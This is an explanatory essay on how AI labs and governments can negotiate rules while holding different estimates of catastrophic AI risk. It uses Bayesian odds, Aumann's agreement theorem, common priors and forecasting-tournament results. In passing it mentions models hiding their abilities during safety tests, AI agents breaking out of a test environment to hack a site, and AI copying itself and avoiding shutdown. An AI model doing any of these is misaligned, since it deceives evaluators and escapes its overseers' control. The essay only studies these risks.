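# Governing AI when labs and states hold lastingly different beliefs about its risks

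## What it means for labs and states to disagree about AI risk

Labs (the companies that build the most capable AI systems) and the governments that regulate, buy or compete over those systems differ widely on how dangerous AI is. Some researchers and executives see a substantial chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, meaning a disaster that harms everyone, whoever built the system. Others, in companies and in governments, consider the chance negligible. Both groups have to live under the same laws and, if states ever conclude any, the same treaties. They therefore need a way to agree on rules while disagreeing about how likely a catastrophe is.

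### The statements of September 2026

The disagreement became public during one week in September 2026. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after about three years of doing research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon gave no probability, but his colleague Evan Hubinger did. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that their makers intend. Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026) quotes his reply: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* reproduces a longer quotation, in which Hubinger writes that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger therefore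 presents the belief that extinction is possible as shared, but the probability as his own estimate.

On Wednesday the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of neural networks, about the same figure. He said 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. On Thursday reporters asked President Donald Trump whether he was concerned about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He was concerned that the United States would be "put in a very bad position" if it did not win AI, and said it led China by about a year.

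Trump gave no probability in his answer. A president could have given the same answer whether he thought the chance of extinction was one in a million or thought it was 3% and ranked it below losing to China. Within days, he dismissed fears of imminent extinction as a hoax, according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026). That is closer to a claim about likelihood, though by saying "hoax" he also accused somebody of bad faith.

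Press reports altered several of these statements, which makes the numbers harder to compare. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) gives Hinton's probability as "over 10%", but in the words it quotes, he endorses only 10%. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, attaches the condition "without proper safeguards" to Hubinger's figure. The sentence in which Hubinger gave the figure has no such condition, so the report turns a forecast of what will happen into a forecast of what would happen without safeguards. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *“AI教父”辛顿*, attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon.

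### A cautious party and a confident party

Two imaginary parties simplify the problem: a cautious one that puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and a confident one that puts it at 1%. Both estimates refer to the same event, by the same date, with AI development continuing on its present course. Nobody stated this exact pair in September, and the 1% is not Trump's, since he gave no figure, but both numbers have come up in public discussion. Hinton spoke in October of 10–20% over the coming decades, and 凤凰网 reports that he said in the BBC interview it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1%.

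A disagreement about AI risk may be between two labs, two states, or a lab and its regulator, and in the last case either one may be the more cautious. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission called for global rules that week. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official rejected the warning as a "doom loop", while Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw a meaningful risk. In industry, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that Hinton's number is based on neither science nor research.

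The people in an organisation also don't share a single belief about AI risk. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees of AI developers were generally more concerned. When a lab or state is treated as a "party" with a probability, that probability is whatever estimate it bases its decisions on.

The more cautious party may still move faster. Fortune (2026) describes a theory in which a lab tries to build powerful AI first because it expects no rival to act as responsibly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports a similar complaint from Coxon, who said that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

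### Priors, evidence and common knowledge

A *prior* is the probability a party gives to an outcome before considering the evidence under discussion, and a *posterior* is the probability it gives afterwards. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the chance that an outcome happens divided by the chance that it does not. The cautious party's prior of 20% gives odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 1/4, and the confident party's 1% gives 0.01 / 0.99 = 1/99.

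The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an advanced model hides its abilities during a safety test. If this had a 50% chance in a world headed for catastrophe and a 10% chance in a world that is not, the likelihood ratio is 50 / 10 = 5.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, joins these quantities:

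posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The cautious party's posterior odds are 1/4 × 5 = 5/4, a probability of about 56%. The confident party's are 1/99 × 5 = 5/99, or about 5%. Both parties learned from the same event and agreed completely on what it means, but they are now further apart in percentage points than before.

| Likelihood ratio of the shared evidence | Cautious party | Confident party | Gap in percentage points |
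|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 (reassuring) | 4.8% | 0.2% | about 5 |
| 1 (uninformative) | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| 5 | 56% | 4.8% | 51 |
| 25 | 86% | 20% | 66 |
| 100 | 96% | 50% | 46 |

The cautious party's odds remain about 25 times the confident party's in every row, because the rule multiplies both by the same factor. Evidence strong enough to raise the confident party to 20%, where the cautious party started, raises the cautious party to 86%. A negotiator waiting for a warning sign to bring the two sides together may therefore see each new sign widen the gap in percentage points for a long time. Reassuring evidence narrows that gap much sooner.

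The last basic term is *common knowledge*. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Private messages do not create it. If two governments exchange their estimates and then confirmations over a channel that delivers nine messages in ten, the chance that ten in a row arrive is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, and even then the sender of the tenth cannot tell that it arrived. A joint announcement in one room creates common knowledge at once. Coxon's post passed 150 million views and Trump spoke to reporters, so what each side says about extinction is now close to common knowledge, though that does not make their beliefs common knowledge.

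### Four reasons for stating different numbers

A gap between risk estimates of, say, 20% and 1% can come from different information, different priors, different interests or values, or different interpretations of the question. These causes call for very different remedies, and applying the wrong one wastes effort or does harm.

Disagreement that comes from differing information is the most hopeful case. Lab staff see models before release and the results of internal tests. Suppose a lab and a government both start at 1%, and only the lab observes the test result with a likelihood ratio of 5. The lab moves to about 5% and the government stays at 1%. Marks's remark that more senior staff are more concerned would fit this pattern if senior staff see more, but it would equally fit a company that promotes people who were worried from the start. Governments also have their own information, such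 as intelligence on Chinese developers' progress, and Trump's estimate of a one-year lead presumably drew on some of it. The remedy is for both sides to disclose what they know, through outside evaluators or confidential briefings where the material is too sensitive to publish. Announcing only a probability helps much less, because listeners cannot tell how much evidence it is based on.

Disclosure does not help when the parties have seen the same evidence but started from different *priors*. Hinton told the BBC that people have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than they are, so there are no similar cases from which to calculate a base rate. One party may start from the many feared technologies that did not end the world, and another from what has happened to less capable species when a more capable one arrived, without either making an error in arithmetic. They can also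 disagree about what an event shows. In October Hinton pointed to a recent incident in which AI agents broke out of a sealed-off test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He saw it as something that people had considered fantasy a few years earlier and that had now happened. Someone who thinks that ordinary software failures would produce such break-outs even in a safe world will give the incident a likelihood ratio near 1 and hardly change their estimate of the risk. (Formally this is also a difference in priors, since a complete prior includes expectations about what evidence each kind of world would produce.) The parties can still write down in advance which future observations would change their estimates and by how much, or look for rules that each finds acceptable given its own estimate.

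*Interests* can lead a party to state a risk estimate that it does not believe, and the direction of the bias is hard to guess. A lab might play the danger down to avoid regulation, or play it up because a technology that could end the world sounds valuable. Coxon evidently expected to be suspected of exaggerating. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left before any of his equity vested and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That removes one motive, but it does not show that his judgement is sound or what motivates the colleagues who stayed. A government official who wants to win a race with China also has a reason to play the danger down. The remedy for suspect statements is to look at the parties' conduct or to penalise them for being wrong.

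Parties that agree on the probabilities can still disagree about what to do because their *values* differ. *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (Hagstrom, 2026) reports Trump's summary that AI will bring "more good than bad". This weighs benefits against harms, so a person could say it while thinking the harms quite likely. In the simplest model, a party goes ahead when the odds of catastrophe are lower than the ratio of what it gains from success to what it loses in a catastrophe. At a 10% risk, the odds are 1/9. A government that values technological leadership at one fifth of the loss goes ahead, while one that values it at one twentieth does not. More evidence about the risk will settle this disagreement only if it moves the odds past one party's threshold. Otherwise, the remedy is to bargain over who gets the benefits and who bears the danger.

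Different *meanings of the question* are the easiest cause of disagreement to remove, but they are easy to miss. The time period alone can change an estimate greatly. Hubinger spoke of the next decade. Hinton accepted 10% for roughly that period in September, and in October gave 10–20% for the coming decades. If the danger is a steady 1% a year, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, about 10%, and over 22 years it is about 20%. A party that says 1% and means this year may therefore agree with a party that says 20% and means the next two decades. The assumed conditions matter as much. Someone who expects 20% without safeguards and 1% with them, and who gives even odds that the safeguards will be in place, holds an overall estimate of 10.5% and could honestly quote any of the three figures.

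People also disagree about what such a number is for. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that in September Huang attacked Hinton's figure as an unscientific forecast. Hinton replied in October that he was not forecasting but wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into if they knew. The remedy is a written question that specifies the event, the deadline and the assumed policy, and explicitly asks for a probability. It makes sense to do this first, because the other three causes are hard to see until both parties are answering the same question.

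### Where the tools come from

Most of the theory relevant to this problem was developed without AI in mind. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that parties with a common prior cannot hold different posteriors once those posteriors are common knowledge, and his theorem helps test whether differences in information alone can explain a lasting disagreement. Economists who study asset prices instead assume *heterogeneous beliefs*, meaning that investors know they assign different probabilities and keep them, and work out whose beliefs the price reflects. Political scientists have asked why states fight wars that leave both worse off than a settlement would. One of their answers is *mutual optimism*. If each side gives itself a 60% chance of winning, the two estimates add up to 120%, and there may be no deal that both prefer to fighting. These models need some adaptation for AI because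 one side's loss in a war or a market is often the other's gain, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm both the cautious and the confident party. Hinton expects states to cooperate eventually for that reason, and his only doubt is whether they will do so in time.

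## Separating differences in information from differences in priors

If one lab puts the risk at 20% and another puts it at 1%, a regulator would like to know whether the gap comes from different information, in which case disclosure could close it, or from different priors. Robert Aumann's theorem helps distinguish the two cases.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior must have equal posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge, even when neither knows the other's evidence.

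The proof uses a model with a finite list of possible states of the world, one of which is true. Each party's information sorts these states into groups. The party can tell which group contains the true state, but not which state in that group is true. Each party knows how the other's information sorts the states, and both update by Bayes' rule.

The smallest collection of states that both parties commonly know to contain the true one must consist of whole groups of party one's and whole groups of party two's. If it cut through a group, the party whose group it was might be unable to tell whether the true state lay inside the collection, and then the collection would not be common knowledge. Suppose it is common knowledge that party one's posterior is 20%. Party one must then arrive at 20% in every one of its groups within the collection, so the event has a probability of 20% in the collection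 as a whole. If party two's posterior were commonly known to be 1%, the same reasoning would give the event a probability of 1% in the same collection. Both results cannot be true, because the parties share a prior and it gives the event only one probability in that collection.

If a 20% lab and a 1% lab have common knowledge of each other's estimates, some assumption of the theorem must be false. The common prior is the obvious candidate, but there are others. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* lists four assumptions that the proof needs but Aumann's one-sentence statement leaves out. The parties must commonly know which prior they share, that each updates by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, and that neither has updated on a falsehood. Lederman constructs cases in which the parties share a prior and update correctly on true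 information, yet openly disagree because one of these facts is not common knowledge.

Labs and governments could easily be in that position. An official may suspect that safety researchers have talked one another into alarm, or that a lab's internal test was faulty. Even if the researchers reasoned well from a sound test, the official's doubt is enough to keep the theorem from applying. An acknowledged disagreement is therefore weak evidence of different priors until the parties have dealt with such doubts.

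The conclusion still roughly holds when the assumptions are slightly off. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that near-certainty can replace common knowledge. If each party is nearly sure of the other's posterior, nearly sure that the other is nearly sure, and so on, then the posteriors must be close.

### Reaching agreement by exchanging estimates

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes how parties can reach the agreement in Aumann's theorem. They take turns announcing their current estimates, and each updates on what they can infer from the other's estimate. With a common prior and finitely many groups, the process always ends in agreement.

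A small example shows how a number alone can convey information. There are four equally likely states, and an AI system is unsafe in states 1 and 4. Party one cannot tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Party two can recognise state 4 but cannot tell 1, 2 and 3 apart. The true state is 1.

Party one knows that the state is 1 or 2 and announces a probability of 1/2 that it is unsafe. It would have announced 1/2 in states 3 and 4 as well, so party two learns nothing. Party two knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, only one of which is unsafe, and announces 1/3. In state 4 it would have been certain and announced 1, so it is now common knowledge that the state is not 4. Party one already knew this and announces 1/2 again. If the state had been 3 or 4, party one would now have known it was 3 and announced 0. From this repeated announcement, party two concludes that the state is 1 or 2 and revises its own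 estimate to 1/2.

The parties can agree without having used all their information. Suppose party two could instead tell states 1 and 3 from states 2 and 4, but could not tell apart the states within either pair. Both parties would announce 1/2 and agree at once. But party one knows that the state is 1 or 2, and party two knows that it is 1 or 3, so sharing their evidence would have shown them that the state is 1 and the system is certainly unsafe.

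Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such failures are rare if the parties announce exact numbers. The failure in the example depends on the four states being exactly equally likely. If state 1 had a probability of 26%, state 2 had 24%, and the others had 25%, party one would announce 52% in one group and 50% in the other, so the other party could tell which group party one was in. Officials who round both numbers to "about half" lose that information, which is a good reason for parties to exchange evidence as well as estimates.

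The process can also look hopeless for a long time. For any number of rounds, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could construct a case in which both parties repeat the same conflicting estimates until the last round and then agree. Their later paper, *Rational Dialogues* (2023), proves that any finite series of announcements could come from two rational parties with a common prior, provided that whenever one party claims certainty, the other agrees immediately. One of its examples is the sequence 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. An observer with only a transcript can therefore never prove that the parties' priors differ, unless one party announced 0% or 100% and the other still disagreed.

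This result concerns what is possible, and the constructions are contrived. A record of many exchanges can still make a common prior implausible. In an example from Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement*, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It may be higher or lower, depending on what else Bob knows, but she should not be able to predict which.

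Real negotiators would find this very strange. After announcing 20%, the cautious party should expect the confident party to move to 20% on average, perhaps to 5% if it has reassuring evidence or to 50% if it has worrying evidence. If the cautious party can confidently predict that the reply will be "still about 1%", then the two do not share a prior or do not trust each other's reasoning. A single such reply is weak evidence of this, but replies that miss the expected figure in the same direction on dozens of questions would be considerable evidence, and forecasting experiments can collect them.

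### How much communication agreement needs

Perhaps honest parties with a common prior disagree simply because they would need too long to exchange everything relevant. Aaronson expected to prove this and found the opposite. For two parties to come within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough for them to exchange a number of messages on the order of

1 / (δε²)

The bound does not depend on how much the parties know. Each message can be as short as two bits, enough to distinguish four possibilities. For the parties to come within 5 percentage points of each other with 90% probability, the formula gives 1 / (0.1 × 0.05²) = 4,000 messages, up to a constant factor.

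For catastrophic risks, however, 5 percentage points is a coarse standard, since estimates of 1% and 5% would count as agreement. Requiring agreement within 1 point raises the figure to 100,000. These are worst-case guarantees, and most conversations would need far less. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends this work to parties that reveal only which action they would take, and finds that the number of rounds need not grow with the number of quantities they have beliefs about. Revealing only actions may suit governments, which often state a policy more readily than a probability.

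Reasoning is a harder constraint than communication, because the parties must work out what each message implies about everything the other might know. Aaronson found a way for parties with limited computing power to imitate ideal Bayesian reasoners, but the time it takes grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he concedes is impractical. At ε = 0.1, the factor 1/ε⁶ alone is a million. He still concludes that complexity is not the main barrier to agreement and that attention should return to why people's priors differ. His result supports that conclusion for the amount of communication needed, but it is much weaker evidence that a ministry could carry out the reasoning.

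### What different priors change

Now suppose the two parties in the four-state example have different priors. Party one still considers the states equally likely, so its prior for "unsafe" is 50%. Party two now gives states 1 and 4 10% each and states 2 and 3 40% each, so its prior for "unsafe" is 20%. Each knows the other's prior, so it can interpret the other's announcements.

| Announcement | With a common prior | With different priors | What the listener learns |
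|---|---|---|---|
| Party one | 1/2 | 1/2 | nothing |
| Party two | 1/3 | 1/9 | nothing new, but it is now common knowledge that the state is not 4 |
| Party one | 1/2 | 1/2 | the state is 1 or 2 |
| Party two | 1/2 | 1/5 | nothing more |

The parties exchange the same information in both versions, and at the end both know that the state is 1 or 2. With different priors, they remain at 1/2 and 1/5, and their disagreement is common knowledge. Further talk cannot change this because neither has any information left to reveal.

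The ratio between the parties' odds is also the same after the exchange as before it. Party one's prior odds were 1 and party two's were 1/4, and after the exchange they are 1 and 1/4 again. The ratio never changes when parties have the same information and agree on its likelihood ratio, which is why the cautious party's odds stay about 25 times the confident party's.

The two parties can still converge eventually even if the ratio is fixed. Suppose independent warning signs keep arriving, each twice as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one. After ten signs, the cautious party is at 99.6% and the confident party at 91%. After fifteen, both are above 99.6% and the gap is about 0.3 percentage points. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that anyone who gives the truth some probability will eventually learn it from informative evidence. Economists have often used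 this argument to justify assuming a common prior, reasoning that shared experience should have removed the differences.

### When the parties are unsure what the evidence means

Savage's argument requires each party to know how probable the evidence is in each kind of world. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, found that if two parties are even extremely slightly unsure of these probabilities, they may disagree forever despite seeing the same unlimited series of signals.

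Their central example also applies to safety testing. Suppose a test either flags an AI model or passes it, and both parties see its results on more and more models. The cautious party thinks the test flags very nearly 70% of models in a world headed for catastrophe and 30% in a safe world. The confident party thinks the figures are very nearly 72% and 28%. Each also gives a tiny probability to the test being worthless, in which case any rate of flags is equally likely in both worlds.

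If the long-run rate turns out to be 70%, the cautious party becomes almost certain of catastrophe. The confident party sees a rate that a working test would hardly ever produce, decides that the test is worthless, and goes back to its prior of 1%. The possible outcomes in the limit are:

| Long-run share of models flagged | Cautious party | Confident party | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
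| 70% | about 100% | 1% | 99 |
| 72% | 20% | about 100% | 80 |
| 30% | about 0% | 1% | 1 |
| 28% | 20% | about 0% | 20 |
| any other | 20% | 1% | 19 |

Before the first result comes in, each party is almost sure that it will learn the truth and that the other will not, so both can predict a lasting disagreement. For priors of 1/3 and 2/3, Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the final estimates always differ by at least 1/3. For priors of 20% and 1%, the minimum difference is only one percentage point, because a reassuring result can lower the cautious party's estimate almost to the 1% where the confident party started. A worrying result can leave them almost 100 points apart.

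The parties may also seem to converge before they separate. Fifty test results are too few to distinguish a rate of 70% from one of 72%, so both parties would take 35 flags out of 50 as a clear sign of danger. Several thousand results are enough, and at that point the confident party begins to doubt the test. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that estimates can stay very close for long periods and still end far apart. Two governments whose estimates have moved together for a few years should not assume that this will continue.

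The example assumes that each party has a very narrow idea of how a working test behaves, and the result does not hold for every kind of uncertainty. The parties still come to agree if their expectations follow something like a normal distribution, in which the probability of a rate drops very fast as it gets further from what they expect. They may not agree if that probability drops slowly, and few negotiators could say which case applies to them.

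This behaviour is familiar, however, and not irrational. Acemoglu and colleagues describe inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence and residue at three is close to proof, but residue everywhere in the country suggests that the instruments are faulty. A safety test that flagged every model would divide a cautious and a confident lab in the same way. The remedy is to try the test on models for which the answer is known. A lab can train some models to hide their abilities, mix them with ordinary ones and count how many the test catches. This narrows the disagreement about what a flag means, but not about how likely a flagged model is to cause a catastrophe.

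### Whether rational parties must share a prior

Economists and philosophers have argued for decades over whether reasonable people can start from different priors. If they can, a disagreement that remains after full disclosure may not involve a mistake. If they can't, somebody has made a mistake, and it makes sense to look for it.

Economists call the first view the Harsanyi doctrine, after the game theorist John Harsanyi. Aumann defended it, writing in 1998 that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". The doctrine is attractive because it treats a probability as a response to evidence. If two labs have identical evidence, the lab that puts the risk at 20% cannot point to anything that the lab that puts it at 1% has missed.

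Morris (1995) asked why economists accept that people have personal utilities, which measure how much they want things, but not personal probabilities. In Savage's theory both come from the individual's own choices, so it seems arbitrary to let one vary between people and not the other. Morris's other argument, which Lederman quotes, starts from Aumann's theorem that people with a common prior could never publicly disagree about anything. Apparently rational people do so all the time, so Morris concludes that a theory that assumes a common prior will miss something important. The four hidden assumptions Lederman identifies weaken this second argument, since people may disagree publicly because one of those assumptions fails, not because their priors differ, but they do not affect the comparison with utilities.

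In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Faruk Gul doubted that the assumption of a common prior means anything. A prior is supposed to be what a party believed before it received any information, but no lab or government was ever in that position. Each starts with its present beliefs, its beliefs about the other side's beliefs, and so on. Gul argued that if these are all there is, it is meaningless to speak of an earlier stage at which everyone agreed.

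Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, responded to this kind of objection by looking for a definition that uses only present beliefs. Under one such definition, present beliefs fit a common prior exactly when there is no bet from which, as a matter of common knowledge, both sides expect to gain. The no-trade theorem in finance draws on the same idea. This definition gives the assumption a practical meaning even if the original prior is a fiction. If two labs would bet against each other on next year's test results, each knowing why the other accepts, they are behaving as if they differ in more than their information.

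Many models of war also rely on the assumption of common priors. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* emphasises that dropping this assumption does not make every outcome equally possible. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, a 2025 paper on agreement between people and AI systems, derives limits on how fast agreement can be reached without common priors.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, allows that priors might differ but asks each party to explain where its own came from. He imagines two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and who both attribute the disagreement to priors. Some process, such as genetic inheritance, upbringing or training, must have given them those priors, and each astronomer can have beliefs about how it works. Hanson calls these beliefs a *pre-prior*. He requires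 a party's prior to equal what its pre-prior implies once the party learns which priors everyone received.

Suppose the cautious party, whose prior puts the risk at 20%, imagines having swapped priors with the confident party, whose prior puts it at 1%. Under Hanson's condition, the cautious party's pre-prior must put the risk at 20% given the actual assignment of priors and at 1% given the swapped one. It must therefore believe that AI would be less dangerous if the priors had been swapped. If it thinks the swap would have made no difference to the danger, the two figures ought to be equal, and it cannot consistently keep a prior that differs from the confident party's. The same argument applies to the confident party.

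The condition is hard to meet for a researcher who is cautious by temperament, or for an official who is optimistic because optimists get appointed. People are no more likely to have anxious temperaments in worlds where AI is dangerous. If a lab replies that its prior is better because its staff have worked closely with the systems, it is claiming to have more information, which the staff can describe and the other side can examine.

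*Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the objection that a modern person can regard the self who would have been born in the Dark Ages as mistaken without giving up any present beliefs. Hanson accepted that such a person violates his prerationality condition, but replied that he was disputing the claim that sane people, who all believe one another sane, can reasonably start from different priors. To keep its prior, a party must therefore assert that the process that formed the other side's beliefs was defective in a way that its own was not. A safety team might say this of a company whose income depends on releasing models, and the company might say it of a team that hired only worried people. Both claims can be investigated, though Hanson's argument does not determine which probability the parties should settle on.

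### A procedure for locating the disagreement

Two parties that want to know why they disagree can work through four steps, once they have agreed on a precisely worded question.

1. They exchange information, confidentially where necessary. Each records its estimate before and after every disclosure.
2. They exchange estimates over several rounds, without rounding. Before each round, each party writes down what it expects the other to answer.
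3. They compare likelihood ratios. For every important piece of evidence, each party states how probable it was in a world headed for catastrophe and in a world that is not.
4. They calculate how much of the remaining gap comes from those likelihood ratios and how much is left over.

A gap that shrinks in the first step came from differing information. If it shrinks only in the second, the numbers were conveying something that the briefings had left out, and the parties should ask what it was. The last two steps use a version of Bayes' rule for two parties:

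ratio of posterior odds = ratio of prior odds × ratio of likelihood ratios

Suppose the parties have finished exchanging estimates and are still at 20% and 1%. They pick two pieces of evidence: an incident in which AI agents broke out of a test environment, and a safety test in which a model hid its abilities. The following figures are invented to show the calculation.

| | Cautious party | Confident party | Ratio |
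|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of the break-out | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Likelihood ratio of the hidden abilities | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both together | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Present odds of catastrophe | 1/4 | 1/99 | 24.75 |
| Odds without this evidence | 1/48 | 1/198 | about 4.1 |

Without the two events, the parties' probabilities would have been about 2% and 0.5%. On a logarithmic scale, which turns the multiplication into addition, their different readings of the evidence account for about 56% of the gap, including 43% from the break-out alone. They would do better to study how often ordinary software faults cause break-outs than to hold another general debate about AI risk. If their likelihood ratios had matched, the whole factor of 24.75 would have come from their priors, and they could turn to Hanson's question about the origins of those priors or look for rules that both could accept without changing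 them.

If the two events are related, each party must judge the second on the assumption that the first has already happened, or it will count the same evidence twice. People can easily choose likelihood ratios that justify a conclusion they have already reached, so it is better to write the ratios down before running a test. As Gul's objection suggests, the odds in the last row may never have been anyone's actual belief. The parties can still use those odds to decide where to direct their effort, provided that both have given honest numbers, but a lab about to sell shares or an official determined to beat China could complete all four steps with invented ones.

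## Measuring the disagreement and checking whether it is sincere

Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has asked AI specialists and *superforecasters* (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Their answers provide the best figures on the disagreement, because most of them had little financial or political reason to misstate their beliefs. If they still disagree widely, labs and governments could honestly disagree just as widely.

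### The tournament and the eight-week argument

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded 169 participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

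Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never heard the best arguments, or that the tournament's experts were the wrong people to make them. The institute therefore organised an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents investigate a question together and look for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that 22 people took part for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had suggested many of this second group.

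The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants debated on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

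| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points. The concerned group's odds fell from about 330 times the sceptics' odds to about 210 times, still far more than the factor of 25 between the cautious and the confident party. Only part of this change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

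Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining disagreement. Each side could list the other's best arguments, with one exception. When the sceptics summarised the case for concern, they left out the concerned group's argument that human survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own leading argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Each side treated the outcome it expected as the default and asked the other to justify a long chain of events, which looks like a difference in priors.

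The two groups agreed about more than one would expect from their headline numbers. Both thought it likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. They differed mainly about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

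The sceptics were also more worried than the label implies. They gave a median probability of 1% to AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, compared with 32% in the concerned group. One sceptic wrote that the policy response should be the same at 1% as at 25%, since both were far too high.

Rosenberg and colleagues published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Its result is not unusual for an adversarial collaboration. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in these collaborations on other subjects said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said the answer was complicated.

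### How to measure a crux

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a party's estimate of the risk by a large amount. Rosenberg and colleagues also took account of how likely each answer is, because an event that would alarm everyone does little to settle a dispute if it almost certainly won't happen. They measured a crux by its *value of information*, which is the amount of uncertainty a party expects the answer to remove. If a party gives a catastrophe the probability p, its uncertainty is

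H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when the party is certain and highest at 50%. For a catastrophe U and a yes-or-no question C,

value of information = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U given yes)) + (1 − P(C)) × H(P(U given no))]

Suppose the cautious party puts the risk at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, its estimate of the risk will rise to 28%, and otherwise it will fall to 15.7%. By the formula, this question reduces uncertainty by only about 2%, yet it would have ranked among the best for the concerned group. Even when Rosenberg and colleagues took the best question for each participant, the median reduction was about 5% in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics.

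A question can sound important but have no value because its answer would not change a forecast. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the data and code behind the study, a sceptic with the alias Eve put the existential risk at 3% and would have kept it there whether or not AI-driven cyberattacks became common and deadly by 2030.

The second measure, *value of discrimination*, compares how far apart two parties are now with how far apart they expect to be once they know the answer to a question. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and both would say less than 1% if it did not. They mainly disagree about growth, so their disagreement about the risk will almost disappear in 2030. A question has a negative value when the parties expect its answer to drive them further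 apart.

Nobody in the study found a question like Alice and Bob's. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

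| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Chance of "yes" (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds these dangerous abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views on the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
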